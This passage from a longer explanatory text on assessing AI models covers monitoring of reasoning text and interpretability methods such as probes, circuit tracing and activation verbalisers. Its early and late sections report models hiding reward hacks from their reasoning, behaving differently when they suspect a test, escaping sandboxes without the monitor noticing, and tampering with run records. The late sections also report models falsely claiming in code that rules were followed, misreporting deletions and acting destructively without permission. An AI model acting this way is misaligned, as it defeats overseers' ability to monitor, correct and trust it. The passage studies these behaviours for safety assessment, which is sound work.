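Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning text without any instruction to do so. Cheng quotes a passage from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the model's reasoning text affected its rewards. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related vocabulary in the reasoning fell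 by 61%. In a comparable run where training no longer used the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A reader of the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end, and could not have told from the text which stage it came from. Assessors who want to rely on chains of thought therefore also need outside-the-box evidence about whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

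Training can also make a chain of thought more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. When applied to three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, the method improved monitoring in all three. It needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach a model to evade one. But it rewards text that helps predict the output, and text can do that without describing how the model reached the output.

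### Models that suspect a test

Slack and colleagues had to build a separate detector so that their discriminatory system could recognise test queries, but language models may be able to recognise tests without one. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

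A model may consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To find out whether its behaviour changes, the assessor has to run the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare the results. Until then, good behaviour and a frank chain of thought in the test are both weak evidence about behaviour in use. The 96% figure probably comes from what the model wrote, which would make it hard to interpret. If the next model scores 50%, it may suspect tests less often, or it may just write its suspicions down less often.

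Monitoring a model's actions instead of reading its account of its reasoning has also become less reliable. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

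Reading a model's written reasoning can still reveal real misbehaviour. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. The institute considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

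### Accounts that help people predict

A model's account of its reasoning could still be useful. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* using counterfactual simulation, in which people predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. The yes-or-no questions required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered them and gave two kinds of explanation, a chain of thought and a justification after the fact.

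The human part of the study used only GPT-4's explanations. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then guessed again after seeing GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Chance or seeing the questions a second time could account for a difference that small. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence this much while adding so little accuracy could easily leave an assessor worse off.

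Two language models acting as judges seemed to gain far more than the people did, about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. The results below are for chains of thought and follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Explanation shown | Made a guess | Right when it guessed | Right overall |
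|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

Much of the gain came from the judges guessing more often. If a coin toss had settled each case that a judge declined, GPT-3.5-turbo would have gone from about 69% to 85% and GPT-4.1 from about 78% to 85%. Those gains are roughly half the reported ones, though still larger than the human gain. The judges were also poor stand-ins for the volunteers, matching their guesses only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

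The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations help people predict a model's answers. One explanation said that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A volunteer used this criterion to predict the model's answer to a new question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred from this that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

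Chains of thought helped the judges no more than justifications written after the answer, which did slightly better on average. This may be because the questions were short enough for the models to answer without writing anything, so the chains of thought may not have shown the steps that decided the answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, and neither was trained, as current models are, to reason at length before answering. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well people could predict a current model from its reasoning.

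Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations were faithful. Even an unfaithful explanation can help readers predict a model's answers by revealing what the model treats as true. In an example from the volunteers' instructions, a model's explanation is that Chinese is not commonly spoken in Brazil, and the reader predicts that the model will answer yes when asked about Portuguese. The prediction is sensible even if the model reached its first answer in some other way. An explanation can also help by describing a different method that gives the same results. A reader who believes a model's account of adding numbers by carrying the one will predict its sums correctly, even if its internals do something else.

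An account that predicts a model's decisions well only on familiar cases can mislead an assessor. Suppose the bank's language model follows Scorer B, which uses postcode, but explains every decision by income and missed payments. As long as applicants' income and postcode bands match, people who read those explanations will predict its decisions perfectly. A prediction test would expose the false explanations only if it included an applicant whose two bands differ.

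## What activations, gradients and weights add

An assessor with query access can test whether a bank's language model uses postcodes, but the model's internals can help answer questions that its outputs don't settle. For example, two different methods may produce the same answer, or a model may represent information that never appears in its outputs.

Claims about internals differ in strength. Suppose the bank builds Scorer B as a small network whose first layer holds three activations: the applicant's income band, postcode band and number of missed payments. The next layer multiplies them by 0, 2 and −3 and adds the results. Information about income is *present* in this network, because anyone can read the income band from the first layer. But the network doesn't *use* it, because changing it would leave the score unchanged. The network does use the postcode band, and the *mechanism* is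 multiplication by 2. Another network might instead look up the points for each postcode band in a stored table. Both networks would give every applicant the same score, so an assessor would have to look inside to find out which mechanism the bank's network uses.

### Gradients

Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The assessor picks one case and one output to explain, and software works backwards through the network to find all the gradients in a single pass. A common version of the score is

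attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of an input or activation, y is the output and ∂y/∂xᵢ is the gradient. Take an applicant in band 5 for both income and postcode, with two missed payments. Under Scorer B, income gets 5 × 0 = 0, postcode gets 5 × 2 = 10 and missed payments get 2 × −3 = −6. Scorer A would give the 10 to income instead, so this calculation distinguishes the two scorers without any invented applicants.

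A large attribution is evidence that the output is sensitive to that input near the case in question. Attributions can mislead about larger changes to an input. Suppose the bank caps Scorer A's scores at 10. An applicant in income band 9 with no missed payments would score 18 without the cap, so they get 10. A slightly higher or lower income changes nothing, so the gradient is 0 and income gets an attribution of 0. Yet the same applicant in band 1 would score 2, and the bank would refuse them.

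*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists *integrated gradients* among the methods researchers developed to explain single decisions by larger networks. The method reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the real input. If the baseline is band 0, the gradient is 2 up to band 5 and 0 from there to band 9, so the average is 10/9. Multiplying that by nine bands gives income the full 10 points. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline.

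### Probes and the user's politics

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, an assessor runs the model on inputs with known labels, such as messages from conservative and liberal users, and records the activations at a chosen layer and a chosen point in the text. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation) and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives a total, which σ turns into a probability p that the user is conservative. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −4, the total is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels but leaves the model unchanged. The assessor then measures the probe's accuracy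 on new examples.

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in networks' activations, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form simple enough for the probe to read, but not that the model uses it. A probe on the first layer of the small network would read income perfectly, although the network doesn't use it.

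Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. If every past applicant's income band matched their postcode band, an assessor could delete the income activation and a probe for income would still succeed by reading the postcode.

Casper and colleagues suggest using a probe to show that a model can't do something. In their example, an auditor worries that a model will be sycophantic, answering differently depending on whether users say they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for signs of pandering in examples of the model's answers. They argue that if no classifier could distinguish the two kinds of user using the model's internal representations, this would be stronger evidence that the model will reliably avoid this kind of sycophancy.

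A network computes each layer from the ones before, so if the activations at some layer contain nothing about the user's politics at any point in the text, the later layers cannot respond to the user's politics. Example answers, however many there were, could not rule out such a response.

But a failed probe shows only that this probe didn't find the information. The auditor may have looked in the wrong place. Anthropic's researchers have found that models often store important information on line breaks and punctuation marks, so a probe on the last word of a message could miss it. The probe may also have been trained on too few examples, or the wrong kind. A probe trained on users who state their politics may not work for users who reveal them by mentioning a newspaper.

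The information may also be in a form that the probe can't detect. Suppose two activations are both high or both low for conservative users, while for liberal users one is high and the other low. Comparing the two activations would identify the user's politics. But neither activation alone indicates the user's politics, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would do no better than chance.

How much a probe's failure should count depends on how likely the probe was to find the information if it were present. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the information is present, and that the probe would find it 90% of the time if it were. A failure lowers the chance to about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55). If the probe would find it only half the time, a failure lowers the chance to 33% (0.25 out of 0.75).

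A probe of a capable model will usually find the user's stated politics, whether the model panders to them or ignores them. If a user writes "I'm a conservative", a model that can later answer "What did I say my politics were?" must carry that information somewhere. To find out whether the model panders, the auditor has to change the activations, or send the same question from users with different stated politics, and see whether the answers change.

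### Changing activations

*Ablation* removes part of a network's computation, for example by setting an activation to zero. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from another run. Both measure how the change affects the output. The assessor needs one or two inputs and permission to alter activations while the model runs.

The applicant with two missed payments who is in band 5 for both income and postcode scores 4 in the small network. Another applicant is in band 4 for both. Copying the second applicant's income activation into the first applicant's run leaves the score at 4, but copying the postcode activation instead lowers it to 2. The network therefore uses the postcode band and not the income band.

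Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the state as an intermediate step and had not just memorised the sentence, although the researchers also found a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin.

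The researchers also gave the model a medical case in which a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's activations represented it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which would point to a gallbladder problem. The model's written rationale had also named pre-eclampsia, and in this case the experiment supports that rationale.

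Ablation can miss something the model uses if another part of the network can take over, just as removing a guarantor makes no difference to an applicant who also has a high income. The direction of the change can matter too. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model) describes an example. An early version of the model had searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic reran the episode with *steering* (adding a fixed pattern to the activations), using a pattern associated with unsafe and risky code.

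Suppressing the pattern made the model less likely to search for credentials, because the idea never came up and the model carried on by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying it also made the search less likely, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Suppression alone would have suggested that the pattern promotes the behaviour, and amplification alone would have suggested the opposite.

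Such experiments can show that a model uses something, but not how it uses it. In the small network, patching would show that the postcode activation matters, but not whether the network multiplies it by 2 or looks it up in a table.

### Sparse autoencoders

Before researchers can suppress the activity that represents Texas, they have to find it, and a single neuron rarely stands for a single concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a small number of active units, called *features*, chosen from a very large set. It computes

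f = ReLU(W₁h + b) and ĥ = W₂f

where h is the list of activations, f is the much longer list of features, ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training on activations from large amounts of text adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features)

The first term makes the features preserve what was in the activations, while the penalty keeps most features at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages where the feature is most active and looking for what they have in common.

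A probe can look only for concepts that somebody has thought of, whereas an autoencoder produces a list of features for people to interpret. This is valuable because models may solve problems in unexpected ways. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers discovered only after studying the trained model that it used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves.

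An active feature is evidence that some information is present, but the label researchers give it is a hypothesis about what that information is. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal information is irrelevant to a question about the state capital but could matter a lot in another prompt. To claim that the model uses a feature, researchers still have to change the feature and see how the output changes. If researchers find no feature for a concept, the autoencoder may have failed to learn one.

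### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing tries to work out how features combine to produce an answer, which makes it a method for studying mechanisms. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which sparse features take over the work of the original model's neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.
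2. Run it on a prompt and add a correction wherever it differs from the original. Keep the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The two models now give exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the gradient of the later one with respect to it. This is gradient attribution applied inside the network.
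4. Discard the features that contribute least. This typically removes about nine tenths of them and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. Suppress or swap these groups in the original model and check that the effects match the predictions.

Steps 1 to 5 produce a diagram called an *attribution graph*. The graph describes the replacement model, which might compute the same output as the original model in a different way, so it is only a hypothesis about the original until it passes step 6.

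The researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". To learn what each feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it. A feature that responds to the rough size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid.

The graph showed separate, parallel paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95. There was also a path of intermediate precision.

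To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features, setting each to the negative of its original value.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the rough-size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The last-digit path weakens in the same way, and the model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
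| The pair "6 + 9" | The model's answers spread over a range of about 5 |

The answer 98 ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the 9 should have made the model add 6 and 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The evidence for separate paths is stronger, because disturbing one path left the other largely intact.

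Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model in conversation for the sum and how it got the answer. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating what people write about it, but separately learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions. Checking the model's sums could not have shown that its account was false, because the sums were correct.

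The same parts of the model were active in very different text. The "6 + 9" feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To give the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model wrote 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the original sum, since nobody had asked the model to add anything.

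Tracing can also test whether a model did the calculation it writes out. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step in its written reasoning, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. That alone is weak evidence that no calculation took place, since the method misses so much. But when the prompt suggested an answer, the researchers could see Claude working backwards from it to invent intermediate steps that led there.

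These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

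The replacement model is also quite a rough copy. Without the corrections, the best version for a smaller test model chose the same next token as that model only half the time, on prompts where the test model was right but not very confident. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. The figures are from early 2025 and may not apply to newer tools, but an assessor who relies on a trace today should ask how often the method fails.

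### Models that put activations into words

Reading attribution graphs takes training, so researchers have tried having a language model describe another model's activations in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such model, called an oracle, which receives a question with the target model's activations inserted among the words. It trains on questions with known answers, such as what the target's system prompt contained or which words came next. The researchers then test it on harder tasks, like recovering a secret word that the target has learned to hide.

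Nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter most, such as whether a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by training two models together. A *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a text z, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

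‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The formula doesn't even require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language.

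The verbaliser's output still contains false claims. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it may wrongly state that the passage mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually fit the passage's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

The descriptions can also guide experiments. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbaliser's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time. This is evidence that the activations behind the description affected the output, but not that every statement in the description was correct.

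Readers also can't easily tell whether a description contains the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that the conversation transcript alone is enough to solve existing tests of verbalisers, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the target is especially hard to check because the two have much the same knowledge.

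Verbalisers can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what is present in the activations from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A model may therefore represent postcodes even if a verbaliser doesn't mention them. Verbalisers' descriptions are the easiest internal evidence to read, but without further tests they support only a tentative claim that something is present.

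### What developers have found in their own models

Developers already use these methods to test models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. It still did so after researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt, an apparent trigger, with "champagne". The verbaliser's output described the model as preoccupied with the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with replies still in the original language. Any user could have seen the odd behaviour, but access to the internals gave the researchers a lead on its cause, which they then confirmed in the training data.

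Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview's internals to choose which training episodes to read. It monitored autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and flagged episodes in which a feature was unusually active. A language model sorted the flagged episodes, and people reviewed the most worrying. In one of them, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution to the task, so checking only the finished work would have given no reason to flag the episode, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

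In another episode, the instructions prohibited macros (small scripts that automate a task). The model used them anyway and added a line to its code saying that it had not. Anyone reading the code could have spotted the lie, but not its purpose. The verbaliser described the line as a marker meant to fool an automated checker, although the model had written nothing about being graded. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model did, so the episode is evidence that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

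Anthropic also looked for test awareness, which a model's written reasoning may not reveal. It applied a verbaliser to the activations just before each of the model's replies in simulated audits, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of replies, most of which did not mention it, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. It found signs in only seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding work inside the company.

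The difference could partly reflect the verbaliser's own inference. Some of the audits had rather contrived settings, including an illegal online marketplace that sold enriched uranium. A verbaliser that picked up the setting from the activations might itself infer that this was a test. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, and Anthropic called the probe somewhat noisy.

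Steering gave evidence that doesn't depend on the verbaliser. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with being tested in an early version of the model, misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately. The largest effect was on the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Suppressing random patterns had smaller effects or no clear effect. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on representing them as tests, which was not apparent from its ordinary answers. But the patterns might also carry some general caution, and suppressing that would have a similar effect.

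Anthropic also tested steering on real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before that point and let the model continue under different kinds of steering. Patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, and patterns for frustration or paranoia made them less likely, which few people would have predicted from the model's behaviour. The model also paused to think less often when steered towards calm. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, the results are evidence about what causes the behaviour, although the emotion names are only labels for the patterns.

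Anthropic has been less consistent about what to conclude when its tools find nothing. In one episode, the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser found thoughts of a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, but no autoencoder feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned such a feature. In another episode, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. It may well have been, but the absence of an active feature is no stronger evidence here than in the first episode, because the autoencoder might again have lacked the relevant one.

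## Checking whether an account of the internals is true

Attribution graphs, feature labels and successful probes give an assessor only hypotheses about how a model reached its answer. Researchers test these hypotheses by switching off parts of the model. They also test the methods themselves on networks that have learned nothing or whose workings they already know.

### What a circuit has to do

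A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. It should reproduce the behaviour when everything else in the model is turned off, a property circuit researchers call faithfulness. The behaviour should fail when the circuit is turned off, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts.

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the lender who approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor might have a network with a separate path for each. An assessor tests the network on applicants who have both or neither. The income path alone gives the right decision every time, so it reproduces the behaviour. But turning off the income path changes none of the decisions, because the guarantor path still approves the same people. An assessor who ran only the first test would conclude that the lender decides by income,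 and would wrongly predict a refusal for someone with only a guarantor.

The whole network passes the first two tests automatically, but some of its parts may contribute nothing to this decision. The right answer consists of both paths, but each seems unnecessary while the other is present, so the assessor has to remove one before checking whether the other matters.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a similar example to explain why they needed several criteria. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", measuring how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John". The gap averaged 3.56 for the full model. The circuit they identified came within 0.46 of that on its own, or 87% of the full model's performance.

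In the circuit's last step, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers knocked out all these heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backups to the circuit and looked for further omissions by removing the same components from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should have kept behaving alike. They did when the researchers removed random components or whole groups, but a search for the most damaging combinations found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, which showed that the circuit was still incomplete.

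The account of the circuit still helped the researchers find inputs that mislead the model. The circuit works partly by detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages that repeated both names. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit.

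*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the three criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two of the circuits came from models that researchers had built to run a known program.

| Circuit | Performs as well as the model | Nothing relevant left without it | No superfluous connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
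| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name (Mary or John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year for the end of a war | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and half of those in the year circuit without making either less faithful to the model. But both circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, so the original researchers had identified connections that matter for these tasks.

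The failures in this table are more informative than the passes. Each test assumes that the circuit is good and checks for evidence against this, so a pass doesn't confirm that the circuit is good. Shi and colleagues also didn't measure how often their tests of the first two criteria would miss a bad circuit.

The results also depend on how researchers switch a component off. They can set its output to zero or replace it with the component's output on a similar sentence, such as one about a war that began in 1901 instead of 1973. When researchers used replacement, switching off the entire model did less damage on the name and year tasks than switching off the circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros. A claim that a behaviour "fails without" a circuit therefore means little unless researchers report how they switched the circuit off.

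### Networks with nothing to find

Another check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced this control for attribution maps, which highlight parts of an image. If the method produces much the same map for both networks, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. The check is useful because a map that only traces the outline of a dog still looks like a sensible explanation of why a network answered "dog".

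Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each sampled feature and used its description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature. Developers often treat a high score on this test as a sign that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

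The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, which probably gives the autoencoder enough structure to find a feature for a word such as "guarantor". The description "responds to the word 'guarantor'" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

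Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, and the researchers don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour. In one version, each feature's direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start. That allows a good deal of learning, so the close scores don't mean that ordinary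 features are no better than random ones.

In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four autoencoder designs to recover those features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones. If autoencoders trained on real activations behave the same way, they are most likely to miss rare concepts, which may matter most to an assessor looking for dangerous behaviour.

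### Networks with known answers

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing methods on the same tasks. One half covers methods that find circuits. It scores a circuit C in a network N by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over an alternative, and ∅ is the model with everything switched off. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything off and 3 for the circuit, then f = 0.75. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages its distance from 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

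The best methods did much better than random selection. Random circuits scored about 0.7, where lower is better. On the task with Mary and John, the best method scored between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best score was 0.18.

But these scores measure only how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, and the lender's income path would score well too. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to use a circuit they had chosen, and checked whether each method ranked the real connections above the rest. The best method reached an AUC of 0.81. Patching every connection in turn, which had done best on GPT-2 small, reached only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. One reason may be that the researchers used fewer examples for this slow method. Another is that it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss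 a connection when others compensate for the change.

The other half of the benchmark covers claims about what particular activations represent. Suppose an assessor thinks that certain activations hold the carried 1 when a model adds 17 and 25. They can test this by replacing those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the assessor is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. A method that uses the proposed algorithm to learn which directions to look for did best on such tests. Sparse autoencoder features, which were designed to improve on single neurons, did no better than single neurons.

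### When several explanations fit

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to try every possible circuit. One network learned exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of the many ways to compute XOR, one is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

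The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logical steps in an average of about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for parts of the network that might carry out each one. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways, and all of these passed the kind of swapping test that MIB uses for the carried 1.

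| Search | Median number of explanations, two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then find it | 8 | 3,700 |

None of the networks studied had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

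The circuit counts probably overstate the problem, because a circuit only had to reproduce the behaviour, the weakest of the three criteria. Many of the 85 might fail if the behaviour also had to disappear when the circuit was removed. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, which passed a test that changes the network's activations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account for having one extra neuron.

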